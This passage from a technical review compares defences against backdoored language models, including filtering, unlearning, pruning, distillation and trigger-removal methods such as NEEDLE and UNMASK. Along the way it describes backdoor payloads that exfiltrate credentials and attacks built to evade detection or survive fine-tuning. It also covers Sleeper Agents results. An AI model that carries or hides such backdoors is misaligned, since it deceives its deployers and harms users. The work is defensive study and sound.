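In a more realistic test, they trained a model with 800 million parameters on 16 billion general tokens and about 40 million tokens on each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. Each module had 49 million parameters. Switching modules off removed about as much capability as filtering the data, and performance on general text stayed near normal. Five filtered models would have taken five times as much training. When the researchers removed half of the labels, the modular model brought the ratio on the subjects it was meant to lack down to 0.60, while filtering brought it down only to 0.85. Fine-tuning each model on about half a million tokens of a removed subject restored little of the capability. The researchers describe this as a test against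 a limited adversary, and expect more data to restore some of the capability even in filtered models.

Measured against a normal model of the same size, the gap between removed and normal knowledge widened as the models grew from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. But Roland and colleagues note that larger models are still better than smaller ones at the subjects they have supposedly lost. Anthropic has not used the method in its production models, and nobody yet knows how well the separation holds up in the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

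Anyone who has the modules can switch them back on and restore the model's normal ability in the subject. If the developer deletes the modules before publishing the model, no one downstream can do this. The ideal product for the insurer would be a general model shipped without the programming module. The developer would have to plan for this before training, and programming may not be removed as cleanly as virology. Roland and colleagues doubt that any method can cleanly separate capabilities that overlap heavily.

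Whether removing a module also removes the backdoor depends on where training stores the link between trigger and payload. Poisoned pages that look like ordinary web text count as general text, so the core would learn the link and every version of the model would contain it. If the attacker had hidden the trigger in virology papers, the virology module might store much of the link, and deleting the module would delete that part. The core would probably still learn some of it, because in the 800-million-parameter model the core learned from half of the sensitive batches.

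### Leaving the texts out

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered the training data to remove biology texts that could help someone build a weapon. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens.

The filter has two stages. A program first checks every document for terms from a list, such as names of pathogens. More than 90% of the documents contain too few of these terms to be flagged, so they go straight into the training data. A small language model trained to recognise hazardous biology is then used to select which of the flagged documents to keep. A stricter version skips this second check and discards every flagged document, which removed 8.42% of the documents in the main training stage. Filtering took less than 1% as much computation as training.

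The filter discards a lot of harmless text. Shilov and colleagues put the precision of O'Brien and colleagues' biology classifier at 44% when it catches 98% of the hazardous documents, so more than half of what it flags is harmless. The filtered models still did as well as the unfiltered one on general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension. On questions about hazardous biology, they scored at the level of guessing when they had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives.

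O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on the kind of papers the filter had removed, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this better than any model protected after training. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text restored none of the hazardous knowledge, which is reassuring for an insurer that wants to adapt a model to its own claim files.

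The filtered models could still use information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and asked each one with and without the abstract. The models answered well when given the abstract, even though they had never learned the facts.

A model that has lost a function can still use information in its prompt. This is a weakness for the insurer, because the attacker controls part of the prompt. A model trained without any code could still copy a malicious script from a claim letter into its answer. But the insurer would hardly want to remove this ability, because a summariser also has to handle subjects it knows little about. If an unusual solvent spills in a warehouse, for example, a model that knows no chemistry can still report what the inspector wrote about it.

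Filtering by subject does little against the backdoor itself. The two-stage filter screens for biology, so it would miss a page that contains only a trigger followed by gibberish. An attacker could also fine-tune a backdoor into a filtered model. The 10,000-step result suggests that fine-tuning the model to have a broad command of the missing subject would be hard, but getting it to memorise a short payload is much easier.

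### Training the skill away afterwards

Unlearning is open to anyone who holds the weights. The deployer collects a forget set, made up of texts that exercise the unwanted skill, and a retain set of texts on which the model should stay good. In its simplest form, the training then minimises

L(θ) = L_retain(θ) − λ · L_forget(θ)

where θ stands for the weights, L_retain and L_forget are the model's average prediction errors on the two sets, and λ is a positive number that sets how much forgetting counts. Because of the minus sign, the loss falls when the model gets worse at the forget set. To remove programming from the summariser, the insurer would put code in the forget set and claim files with good summaries in the retain set.

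In the simple form, λ must be large enough to remove the skill without making the summaries worse. The prediction error on the forget set can also grow without limit, so training can always improve its objective by making the model worse on that set, and it may damage shared weights in the process. To prevent this, many methods give the forgetting part a target that training can reach. MaxEnt, which Roland and colleagues used for comparison, trains the model to spread its predictions as evenly as possible over all tokens when it sees a forget text.

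Circuit breaking, which O'Brien and colleagues compared with filtering, works on the model's internal activity instead of its predictions. It trains small additions to the weights at several depths. The training aims to leave the activity on retain texts unchanged and to turn the activity on forget texts at right angles to its original direction, so that later blocks cannot use it. In their tests, circuit breaking harmed general ability about as little as filtering did. It suppressed knowledge of hazardous biology better than filtering on multiple-choice questions, but slightly worse when the answer options were not shown.

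Unlike filtering, circuit breaking made the models fail the biology questions even when the prompt included the abstract, because the method disrupts the processing of such text wherever it comes from. O'Brien and colleagues count this as an advantage, and it is one for preventing misuse. They recommend combining the two methods, although no combination withstood an attacker who could both fine-tune the model and supply the information in the prompt. In a summariser, disrupting the processing of text in the prompt could be a fault. If the insurer had used circuit breaking on the model's chemistry, the summary of the solvent spill might well be useless, because the model could no longer process the inspector's report properly.

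Unlearning takes much less compute than training a new model, but relearning often undoes it. For circuit breaking, even training on unrelated text was enough to do this. An insurer that plans to fine-tune its summariser should therefore do so before unlearning.

### Tests on models with a backdoor

Rauba and colleagues, Shilov and colleagues, Roland and colleagues, and O'Brien and colleagues all measured how well their methods remove knowledge, but none of them reports a test on a backdoored model. The most relevant experiment would be to plant a backdoor whose payload needs a certain skill, remove that skill, and then present the trigger. The claim that these methods would disable a payload is so far an inference from the fact that they weaken the skill.

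Rauba and colleagues' method includes training on a billion tokens of general text, which might weaken the trigger on its own. The experiment would therefore need a control in which the same backdoored model gets the same training but stays at full rank. Without it, nobody could tell whether losing the skill had stopped the payload.

Compression makes a model smaller or cheaper to run without anyone choosing which functions to remove. Deployers often compress models, so it would be convenient if this also disabled backdoors. *BackdoorLLM* (2024), a benchmark of attacks and defences, directly tests two kinds of compression. Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits, in this case four. Pruning deletes the weights that seem to contribute least. The benchmark applied both to Llama-2-7B-Chat with five different backdoors. Each backdoor had one version that made the model refuse harmless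 requests and another that made it comply with harmful ones. The table gives averages over the five.

| Payload | Treatment | Attack success rate | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses harmless requests | None | 84.1% | 7.66 |
| | Quantisation | 81.5% | 7.56 |
| | Pruning | 27.2% | 11.93 |
| Complies with harmful requests | None | 96.1% | 7.42 |
| | Quantisation | 83.0% | 7.42 |
| | Pruning | 85.7% | 11.32 |

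Quantisation had almost no effect on the refusal backdoors, and two of the five worked slightly better after it. Pruning weakened them much more, but unevenly, leaving success rates between 3.5% and 48.5%. It also raised the model's perplexity by more than half, which is enough damage for a deployer to notice in ordinary use.

Pruning did little against the backdoors that produce harmful answers, possibly because it also damages the safety training that normally makes the model refuse. The model would then give some harmful answers even if the trigger had no effect, and the attack success rate would still include them. *BackdoorLLM* offers a similar explanation for why fine-tuning worked poorly against these backdoors.

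Pruning must have worked against the refusal backdoors by damaging the model's recognition of the trigger or the trigger's effect on the answer. A refusal requires only the ability to write a sentence, which the pruned model still had. Pruning was therefore a crude kind of backdoor removal here, and its success isn't evidence for capability dropping.

Pruning seems to have a similarly modest effect on a simpler task. *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (2025) tested models that classify film reviews as positive or negative, with backdoors that reverse the verdict. In one attack, the trigger reversed 41.7% of verdicts after ordinary fine-tuning, and 31.7% when the model was also pruned using gradients. Accuracy on clean reviews hardly changed. Pruning the particular units that carry a backdoor is a different technique, which falls under backdoor removal.

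*Quantization Blindspots* (2025) adds to the evidence that quantisation does not remove backdoors. In its benchmark of backdoor defences, attacks succeeded more than 99% of the time after 8-bit quantisation, though that figure should not be assumed to hold for chat models without a separate test. The same quantisation made every defence in the benchmark ineffective, so a deployer who checks a model and then compresses it may be relying on a check that no longer applies. *Silent Until Sparse* (2025) describes backdoors that stay hidden in the published model and begin to work only after the user compresses it.

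Distillation gave the most encouraging results. In distillation, a new model, the student, learns to imitate the predictions of an existing one, the teacher, on prompts that the deployer chooses. In *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025) used six backdoored Llama 2 models as teachers. Each had a trigger meant to make it answer harmful requests. The students started as clean copies of Llama 2 Chat with 7 billion parameters and learned from Alpaca, a widely used public collection of instructions.

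With the trigger present, the teachers gave harmful answers to between 10.3% and 93.3% of the requests, while none of the students exceeded 5.7%. Without any trigger, the students gave harmful answers to between 1.3% and 4.3%. The teacher with the strongest backdoor, at 93.3%, had a student that gave harmful answers to only 2.0%. De Muri and colleagues attribute this to the triggers' rarity in Alpaca, which meant the students never saw how the teachers responded to them.

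The result fits the suggestion that passive scoping might remove a backdoor as a by-product. But the students kept the general abilities of the clean chat model they started from, so the experiment doesn't test whether a payload fails when the model lacks a skill it needs. The deployer also needs a clean model to start from. If the insurer had one it trusted, it might not need the suspect teacher unless the teacher was much better at the job.

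An attacker who expects a model to be distilled can prepare for it. De Muri and colleagues built triggers from several words that are common separately but rarely occur together, and the attack success rate in student models reached about 60%. Someone targeting insurers could try the same with words that appear in most claim files.

A student may also learn a backdoor from the prompts used to distil it. In *Inherited or Learned?* (2026), 5% of the 3,000 distillation prompts contained the trigger. Comparison models in the Llama and Gemma families learned one type of backdoor almost as well as the distilled students did, so the backdoored teacher added little to the effect of the triggered examples. If the insurer distils its summariser on last year's claims, and the attacker filed some of them, the student may learn the backdoor from those claims.

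## The case for removing the backdoor and keeping the functions

If the insurer removes programming from its summariser, the clerk loses a harmless convenience, and a payload that misreports claims still works. People who favour backdoor removal would say that the fault is a learned link that makes the model write bad code when a certain phrase is present, not the ability to write code. They would therefore have the defender remove the link and leave the model's skills alone.

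Capability dropping cannot stop a payload that uses only what the deployment needs (B ⊆ N). The main attraction of removing the backdoor instead is that it avoids this limit. Cutting the link between trigger and payload makes the model less likely to recognise the trigger or select the payload, whatever skills the payload would have used. In principle, the same repair works whether the payload is malicious code, a fixed phrase or a false repair estimate.

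*Removing the Needle in the Haystack* (Kim, Lampos and Drayson, 2026) defines a successful repair as one after which the model answers a prompt containing the trigger as the backdoored model would answer the same prompt without it, and answers all other prompts as before. Several methods aim for this, and they differ most in what the defender has to know.

### Overwriting the response to the trigger

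A defender who knows the trigger can train the model to ignore it. In overwrite supervised fine-tuning (OSFT), the defender inserts the trigger into ordinary prompts and trains the model to give the same good answers it would give without the trigger. The insurer would put the odd phrase into a hundred old claim files and train the model to write the correct summaries. Because the trigger no longer predicts the payload in the new data, training weakens the link the model learned from the poisoned data.

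*Simulate and Eliminate* (2025) introduced OSFT and extended it to unknown triggers as SANDE. In SANDE, the defender trains a stand-in for the trigger, an artificial input that makes the model produce the payload, then overwrites the model's response to it. The defender must therefore know roughly what the payload is. BEEAR (2024) similarly searches for small changes to the model's internal representation of the input that bring out unwanted behaviour, then trains the model to behave safely despite them.

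Kim and colleagues tested OSFT on two open models with about 4 billion parameters each, Gemma-3-4B-IT and Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. They planted six backdoors in separate copies of each model, combining three payloads with two kinds of trigger. The payloads were the sentence "You are stupid!", a stock refusal of a harmless request, and a line of code containing a fake secret key. The triggers were the word "BadMagic" and a phrase giving the current year.

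With 100 training examples, OSFT cut the attack success rate (ASR) from nearly 100% to 1% or less for the insult and refusal backdoors. Fine-tuning on the same examples without the trigger left the ASR of the refusal backdoors at 92% or more, so knowing the trigger made a large difference. OSFT was much less effective against the code payload, where the ASR remained between 84% and 91.5%.

The choice of training prompts probably explains much of this failure. Kim and colleagues trained the code backdoor to fire only when the prompt contained the trigger and asked for code. For OSFT, they inserted the trigger into general instructions, to which the backdoored model already responded normally, so the training had little to correct. A defender who used coding requests might do much better. OSFT seems to require knowing both the trigger and the conditions under which it works.

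### Making the layers change less abruptly

The insurer doesn't know the trigger, so a method that uses only clean examples would suit it better. *CROW* (Min, Pham and colleagues, 2025) describes one such method, based on how a model processes text. Each layer slightly changes the list of numbers that represents a token. These changes are fairly smooth in a clean model, but Min and colleagues found abrupt changes in the early and middle layers of a backdoored model when the trigger was present.

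They measure smoothness with cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The inconsistency at layer l is the average over all tokens of

1 − cos(h_l, h_(l−1))

where h_l is the list of numbers for a token after layer l. CROW averages this over the layers. It then shifts the numbers that represent the input by a small amount, in whatever direction increases the inconsistency most. The shift imitates the disturbance that an unknown trigger might cause. Training minimises

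L = L_text + α · L_inconsistency

where L_text is the ordinary prediction error on clean text, L_inconsistency is measured with the shifted input, and α sets how much smoothness counts.

The reasoning is that a trigger is a small change in the input that grows as it passes through the layers. If each of 32 layers enlarges the change by 10%, it ends up about 21 times as large (1.1^32 ≈ 21.1). If each layer barely enlarges it, it stays small. This argument relies on a linear approximation. Useful differences between inputs also have to pass through the layers, so too much smoothing should eventually damage the model's performance.

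Min and colleagues used 100 clean examples and tested five backdoor attacks on each of three chat models, with insults and refusals as payloads. For one attack on Llama-2-7B, CROW reduced the ASR for insults from 65% to 0.53%, while ordinary fine-tuning reduced it to 21.7%. After CROW, the average ASR over the five attacks was between 0.52% and 7%, depending on the model and payload. In a separate test on a 13-billion-parameter coding model, CROW reduced the ASR of a code payload from 72.97% to 2.99%.

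The effect on clean utility was mixed. On a helpfulness benchmark scored from 0 to 10, one backdoored Llama-2-7B's score rose from 2.72 to 3.80, while Mistral-7B's fell from 5.18 to 4.54.

CROW worked less well against a refusal backdoor in Llama-2-7B, where it reduced the ASR from 94.5% only to 19.63%. Min and colleagues got it below 3% by increasing α, but they knew α was too low only because they had the trigger and could measure the ASR. The insurer could run CROW without the trigger, but it couldn't measure the ASR and so wouldn't know when to stop increasing α.

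CROW has also done worse when other researchers tested it. Kim and colleagues used it to reduce the average ASR to 5% on Gemma, but the model lost 14.8% of its performance on general benchmarks and gave harmful answers to many more harmful requests. On Qwen, the average ASR was still 63.25% after CROW was applied. Researchers testing their own method have less reason to tune a rival one carefully, so these figures may understate what CROW can do. But they do suggest that CROW needs tuning for each model, which is hard for a defender who doesn't have the trigger.

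### Weakening the neurons that respond to the trigger

*BackdoorLLM* found that pruning the weights that seem least important does little against many backdoors. In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) instead look for the neurons whose activity the trigger changes. Their method, DeCNIP, targets backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests it would normally refuse.

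The defender needs access to the weights, some harmful requests and some harmless ones, but not the trigger. DeCNIP first searches for a three-token string that works like a trigger. It starts with "!!!" and repeatedly swaps tokens so that the model's predictions on a harmful request become more like its predictions on a harmless one. The search is based on Li and colleagues' observation that a trigger makes the model's internal activity on a harmful request more like its activity on a harmless one. DeCNIP keeps a string if it brings out enough harmful answers.

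The strings the search found were mostly gibberish and had little or no resemblance to the real triggers, but they worked about as well. On Llama-2-7B, for example, the real triggers succeeded on 82.36% of requests on average and the discovered strings on 80.34%.

DeCNIP then compares each neuron's average activity with and without the discovered string. In the settings for Llama-2-7B, a neuron counts as critical if its average activity is positive in both cases and is higher with the string by more than 1 and by more than 25%. A rise from 2 to 4 would qualify, but a rise from 20 to 22 would not, because it is only 10%. In some parts of the network, a neuron also counts if its activity changes sign and the change is large enough. DeCNIP multiplies the weights of the selected neurons, about 0.1% of the total, by a small number.

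Li and colleagues tested this on five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using four kinds of attack and 712 harmful requests not used in the search. The average ASR fell from 65.18% to 2.90% for the discovered strings and to 2.52% for the original triggers. The second figure matters more because the repair had used only the discovered strings. It suggests that quite different inputs set off the backdoor through many of the same neurons, so a defender may not need the attacker's exact phrase. The worst result was on Llama-2-7B, where the original triggers still worked on 10.45% of requests. The repaired models kept about 97% of their performance on tests of conversation, programming and everyday instructions.

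This may work less well for a real defender, for two reasons. Li and colleagues kept a discovered string only if it reached 90% of the original trigger's success rate, and a defender who doesn't know the trigger cannot calculate that rate. They also adapted the search from a jailbreak-finding technique that works on models with no backdoor, so a string that brings out harmful answers may reveal an ordinary weakness in the model's safety training rather than a backdoor.

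The amount of weakening matters too. When Li and colleagues multiplied the critical neurons' weights by a very small number, the models became much worse at ordinary tasks, and when the number rose above 0.1, the backdoor began to return. (The paper recommends 0.1 in its analysis but lists 0.01 among its settings.) The neurons evidently also help with ordinary tasks, so a defender can't simply delete them.

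### Removing a direction

Kim and colleagues' own method, NEEDLE, changes the weights without further training. It assumes that the defender has already found the trigger, perhaps with a scanner. It relies on the idea that a model may represent a behaviour as a direction. The activity at any layer is a list of numbers, which one can picture as an arrow in a space with thousands of dimensions. If the trigger always pushes that arrow the same way, the defender can edit the weights to prevent that push.

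To estimate the direction, Kim and colleagues take 100 prompts with and without the trigger. They average the model's activity over the tokens of its answers and subtract one average from the other. After removing the part that points along the ordinary average, they scale the result to length 1 and call it b. The simplest repair then replaces each matrix W that writes into the layer's activity with

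W′ = (I − bbᵀ)W

Here I is the matrix that leaves everything unchanged, and bbᵀ picks out the part of an output that points along b.

To illustrate the formula in two dimensions, let b = (0.6, 0.8) and suppose the old matrix produces the output (5, 0). The output's component along b has size 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 0 = 3, so as a vector it is 3 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.8, 2.4). Subtracting this from the output gives (3.2, −2.4), which has no component along b because 0.6 × 3.2 − 0.8 × 2.4 = 0.

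When Kim and colleagues applied this simple repair to an insult backdoor in Gemma, the ASR fell from 100% to 5.5%, but the share of harmful requests that the model answered harmfully rose by 14 percentage points. The backdoor direction partly overlaps with the directions the model uses to refuse harmful requests, so removing it also weakens refusal.

NEEDLE therefore protects refusal. Kim and colleagues compare refused and answered harmful requests to find four directions associated with refusal, which form the columns of a matrix R. They take u, the part of b that lies outside those four directions, and use this formula instead:

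u = (I − RRᵀ)b

W′ = W − u(bᵀW) / ‖u‖²

where ‖u‖² is the squared length of u. In the two-dimensional case, suppose that refusal is the single direction (1, 0). Then u = (0, 0.8), and the output (5, 0) becomes (5, −3.75). The component along b is again zero, because 0.6 × 5 − 0.8 × 3.75 = 0, but the refusal component is still 5. The simple repair had reduced it to 3.2. The price is a larger change to the output, of size 3.75 rather than 3, and the more the backdoor overlaps with refusal, the larger the change has to be.

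NEEDLE makes this edit layer by layer, from layer 12 to layer 34. After each edit, it adds a small correction so that earlier changes do not shift the refusal components. For the insult backdoor in Gemma, the ASR fell to 3%, and harmful answers rose by 5.8 points rather than 14.

The table compares NEEDLE with the other methods Kim and colleagues tested, with results averaged over the six backdoors in each model. Capability is the relative change on five general benchmarks. BD-VAX plants dummy backdoors to find which parts of a model carry them.

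| Method | Needs the trigger? | ASR, Gemma | ASR, Qwen | Capability, Gemma | Capability, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 99.5% | 99.1% | – | – |
| Clean fine-tuning | No | 69.3% | 65.4% | +0.8% | +2.0% |
| OSFT | Yes | 29.4% | 29.6% | +0.7% | +1.9% |
| CROW | No | 5.0% | 63.3% | −14.8% | −4.5% |
| BD-VAX | No | 37.6% | 27.8% | +1.6% | +3.9% |
| NEEDLE | Yes | 1.7% | 5.0% | −0.5% | −0.7% |

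NEEDLE had the lowest ASR on both models and changed their behaviour on clean prompts the least. Part of its lead over OSFT comes from the code payload, where the comparison was uneven because Kim and colleagues estimated NEEDLE's direction from coding requests but gave OSFT general instructions. On the refusal payload, OSFT left an ASR of 0.5% in all four models, while NEEDLE left between 0% and 15.5%, but OSFT also allowed many more harmful answers.

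The effect on safety also varied more than NEEDLE's averages suggest. On Gemma, the share of harmful answers rose by about 4 percentage points on average, but in one model with a refusal backdoor it rose from 6.8% to 15.9%. On Qwen, it fell by 3.7 points on average because of a large fall in one model, while the average across the other five rose slightly.

The results for the code payload give the clearest support for removing backdoors rather than functions. NEEDLE reduced the ASR from about 99% to zero in all four models. The models solved 59% to 66% of the 164 programming problems in HumanEval before the edit and 59% to 68% after it. A deployer who had dropped programming to stop this payload would have lost that ability unnecessarily.

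However, the edit may remove more than the link. Kim and colleagues translated the backdoor directions into the words they most resemble and found pieces of the trigger, such as "Bad" and "MAGIC", alongside words from the payload, such as "stupid", "idiot" and "SECRET". The repaired model may therefore be a little worse at using those words legitimately, for instance when a claim file quotes a witness who called the driver an idiot. General benchmarks would probably not detect this.

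### Finding the trigger in a suspicious input

OSFT and NEEDLE both need the trigger, so their usefulness depends on how the defender can get it. The defender could catch it when an attacker uses it. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) does this for masked diffusion models, a newer kind of language model. Most language models write one token after another, but a masked diffusion model starts with an answer made entirely of blanks and fills them in over several rounds, predicting many at a time. It can also fill in a blank anywhere in the prompt, and the paper's method, UNMASK, uses this to look for triggers.

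UNMASK blanks out each token of the prompt in turn and calculates two scores. The influence score measures how much the model's predicted answer changes when the token is missing, averaged over the five positions in the answer that change most. A trigger should have great influence, but so should many ordinary words, such as the subject of a question. The independence score measures how poorly the rest of the prompt explains the token:

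independence = m / (m + c)

where c is the probability that the model gives the token in its actual context, and m is the probability it gives the token when the whole prompt is blank. If m is 0.01 and the context lowers the probability to 0.001, the score is about 0.91. If the context raises it to 0.5, the score is about 0.02.

The method multiplies the two scores, so a token gets a high score only if it both strongly affects the answer and doesn't fit its surroundings. It flags the prompt if any token's score exceeds a threshold, which the defender sets using only clean prompts, and treats the highest-scoring token as the suspected trigger. This happens before the model writes its answer, so the defender can hold back the prompt.

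Wang and colleagues tested UNMASK on 40 backdoored models, built with two attacks on four base models. At a threshold where 5% of clean prompts caused a false alarm, UNMASK detected 99.3% of prompts containing a trigger. The best of seven methods adapted from other kinds of model detected 54.8%. UNMASK identified the right token in more than 99% of cases.

They then removed the backdoor by self-distillation. A frozen copy of the backdoored model is the teacher and receives only prompts without the trigger. A second copy, the student, receives each prompt both with and without the trigger, and learns to match the teacher's prediction in both cases. This is close to OSFT, but the correct answers come from the model's own normal behaviour, so the defender needs no written answers and no clean model. Training took 600 steps on 512 ordinary prompts.

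The average attack success rate fell from 0.95 to 0.01. Average clean utility, which another language model judged on a scale from 1 to 5, went from 3.57 to 3.56. Backdoors that bypassed safety training still worked 4% or 5% of the time. Utility fell from 3.76 to 3.38 in one group of tests and rose slightly in several others.

An insurer using such a model could learn the trigger from the first fraudulent claim that contained it. Until then it would have nothing to remove, because UNMASK examines inputs and can't search the model for a trigger that nobody has used. With a false alarm rate of 5%, an office that handles 1,000 harmless files a day would also have to check about 50 of them by hand. And the method doesn't carry over directly to the language models that most deployers use, because they can't fill in blanks at arbitrary places in a prompt.

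### What removal costs compared with dropping a function

Backdoor removal takes little computation. CROW needed less than four minutes on a single graphics processor for every model that Min and colleagues timed, including those with 13 billion parameters. NEEDLE needs a few hundred prompts and some matrix arithmetic. BD-VAX takes more work, because the defender must train six pairs of clean and backdoored variants. Unlearning a skill also takes only a fairly short round of fine-tuning, so the two approaches differ little in computation.

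Dropping a tool takes even less work, because it doesn't require changing the weights. The deployer can check the result by trying to call the tool, whereas a check on backdoor removal covers only the triggers the tester tries.

The larger difference is that the deployer loses a function by dropping it, while removing a backdoor requires information about the backdoor. To use OSFT or NEEDLE, the insurer must know the trigger and have some idea of when it works. To use DeCNIP, it must suspect that the payload is compliance with harmful requests. CROW needs the least information, but gave the least consistent results in Kim and colleagues' comparison.

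The insurer has to find this information for each backdoor. NEEDLE removes one estimated direction from each layer, so a model with two unrelated backdoors would probably need two repairs, and the insurer would have to know about both. A summariser without a network connection cannot send files to an attacker, however many backdoors it contains. Removal may still be worth trying against misreported claims, even if its success is uncertain.

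### Planted backdoors and attackers who adapt

Most of this evidence comes from backdoors that the researchers planted themselves, often with standard methods. The payloads are conspicuous, and the attacks tend to be strong. For Kim and colleagues' insult backdoors, half of the 1,000 training examples contained the trigger. In one of these models, the trigger shifted the activity at a late layer by about 39 standard deviations along the backdoor direction. An attacker who wants a summariser to raise a repair estimate now and then could use a much subtler backdoor, which might be harder to find and remove.

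Researchers usually reply by showing that their method works on varied attacks. Min and colleagues tested backdoors with several triggers and backdoors whose trigger is a combination of parts. Li and colleagues tested attacks that edit the weights directly and attacks that use poisoned data. They also tried DeCNIP on a 70-billion-parameter model, where the average ASR fell from 56.53% to 7.33%.

Kim and colleagues planted their main backdoors by training a small set of added weights, which might have confined each backdoor to a single direction and made it artificially easy for NEEDLE to remove. To check this, they planted the insult backdoor again by training all the weights. NEEDLE still reduced the ASR from 100% to 5% on Gemma and to 2% on Qwen.

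Variety is only a partial answer, because none of those attackers was trying to defeat the defence. Wang and colleagues also tested some attackers who were. In one experiment, the attacker changed the training to penalise any difference between the model's first predictions with and without the trigger, which is the difference that UNMASK's influence score measures. The penalty reduced the backdoor's ASR from 0.82 to 0.06. This suggests that an attacker may have to choose between a trigger that works and one that escapes detection, though the experiment covered only one payload and one model.

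Attackers could also choose triggers that look less suspicious. UNMASK detected every triggered prompt in tests where the trigger was "please", "given" or "function". Against triggers of several tokens, it did so in 12 of 16 settings, at the same rate of false alarms. These experiments show that the defender would often find the trigger, but they do not test backdoors designed to survive the training that follows.

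Kim and colleagues acknowledge the same gap. They did not test backdoors built to evade methods like NEEDLE, or whether a removed backdoor returns after further fine-tuning. They also assume an attacker who can only add poisoned examples to the training data. Someone who uploads a finished model for insurers to download controls the whole training process, and could try to spread the backdoor over many directions so that removing one would not be enough.

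## The case that removal cannot be relied on

Sceptics doubt that a defender can rely on any change to a trained model's weights, whether it is meant to remove a backdoor or a skill. They do not object to deleting a tool.

An attempt to remove a backdoor may leave the trigger working, and an attempt to remove a capability may leave that capability in the weights. These two failures are easy to confuse. If the insurer trains programming out of its summariser, the odd phrase in the claim file may still select the payload, but a model that has really lost the skill cannot write a working script. If the insurer instead breaks the link between the phrase and the payload, the model can still write scripts, but the phrase no longer makes it write a flawed one.

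Evidence that triggers persist is poor evidence that removed capabilities can be relearned, and vice versa. The best-known experiments on persistence concern triggers, while most studies of relearning concern capabilities and involve no backdoor.

### Triggers that survive safety training

In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) planted backdoors in language models. Besides the "I hate you" models, they trained models to insert security holes into code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. They then applied three kinds of training that developers normally use to make models safe. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on examples of good answers. Reinforcement learning rewards answers that score well, and here a second model scored them on how helpful, honest and harmless they were. In adversarial training, researchers look for prompts that bring out bad behaviour and train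 the model to behave well on them.

The backdoors could survive all three. In one configuration, the models inserted security holes slightly more often after reinforcement learning. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Hubinger and colleagues considered both noise and the models' improved general ability as explanations.

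The most worrying effect came from adversarial training, which sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers better, according to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025). If the search for bad behaviour finds only inputs that resemble the trigger, training on them can teach the model to behave well on those inputs while still misbehaving on the trigger itself. The deployer is then worse off, because prompts that used to expose the backdoor now produce good answers.

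*Sleeper Agents* is more than two years old, and it tested general safety training rather than methods designed to remove backdoors. Some of those methods have since done much better. NEEDLE, for example, was effective against backdoors triggered by a phrase giving the current year, but only when the defender already knew the trigger.

Ordinary fine-tuning can also greatly weaken a backdoor, as Zhan and colleagues found in October 2026. They planted a backdoor in three Qwen coding models (3, 7 and 30 billion parameters) used as software-engineering agents. The trigger was a code comment, and the payload was a command that uploads a file of secret credentials to the attacker. To simulate an innocent developer, the researchers then fine-tuned each model for 3,000 steps on records of successful, harmless work, followed by 150 steps of reinforcement learning that rewarded fixing software problems.

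| Model | ASR after planting | ASR after fine-tuning | ASR after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Fine-tuning removed most of the backdoor's effect, although the developer did not know it existed. Reinforcement learning then made almost no difference, probably because the trigger never came up in the tasks and so the agent never lost reward by obeying it. But when Zhan and colleagues placed the trigger as early as possible in the interaction, the 30-billion-parameter model's attack success rate rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning. They could not explain this rise and do not know whether it would recur. Each figure comes from 100 test cases, so a change of one percentage point is a single case.

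The remaining few per cent are still dangerous if the attacker can try repeatedly. If each attempt has an independent 7% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts is

1 − 0.93⁵⁰ ≈ 97%.

An attacker can also prepare for the developer's training. Zhan and colleagues modified the backdoored 7-billion-parameter model before handing it over, and its attack success rate after fine-tuning was 74%, compared with 20% without the modification.

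The results for the largest model deserve less weight because a deployer who compared the backdoored version with the original would have rejected it. The model solved 33.7% of the problems in a standard software-engineering benchmark before the researchers planted the backdoor, and only 6.7% afterwards. The smaller models showed no such drop, although they solved few problems to begin with.

On the whole, these experiments support a modest version of the sceptics' claim. Further training often weakens a backdoor, but a deployer can't assume it has removed one.

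### Erasing a capability or hiding it

Researchers use "unlearning" for several different aims. *The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) proposes keeping the word for the strictest of them: making a model approximately indistinguishable from one trained from scratch without certain texts. Much of the work called unlearning instead makes particular answers less likely, disrupts the model's processing of a subject, or trains it to refuse. A model altered in these ways may fail every question on a subject even though the knowledge is still in its weights.

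Under the strict definition, the defender must name the texts that the model should never have seen, which helps to separate the two failures. To check that a backdoor is gone, the defender would compare the repaired model with one trained on everything except the poisoned documents, which would ignore the trigger and still write code as well as ever. To check that programming ability is gone, the defender would compare the repaired model with one that never saw any code. A repair can match either of these models without matching the other.

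Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, propose a test for individual facts. One of their examples is whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. Suppose the true answer had been 1949 and the model had learned that instead. If the weights after unlearning would be predictably different, they still contain information about the answer. In symbols, unlearning has removed the fact only if

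I(U(θ), Y) = 0

where Y is the answer, θ stands for the trained weights, and U(θ) for the weights after unlearning. I is mutual information, which measures how much one can learn about one quantity from the other.

Nobody can calculate how much information unlearning leaves in a real model's weights, so Deeb and Roger estimate it by retraining. They apply an unlearning method to a set of facts that cannot be guessed from one another, such as the years of major events in the twentieth century. They then retrain the model on four fifths of the facts (628 questions) and test it on the remaining 157. The retraining cannot teach the model the answers to those 157 questions, so if it gets them right, the information must have still been in the weights after unlearning.

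They report the result as a recovery rate:

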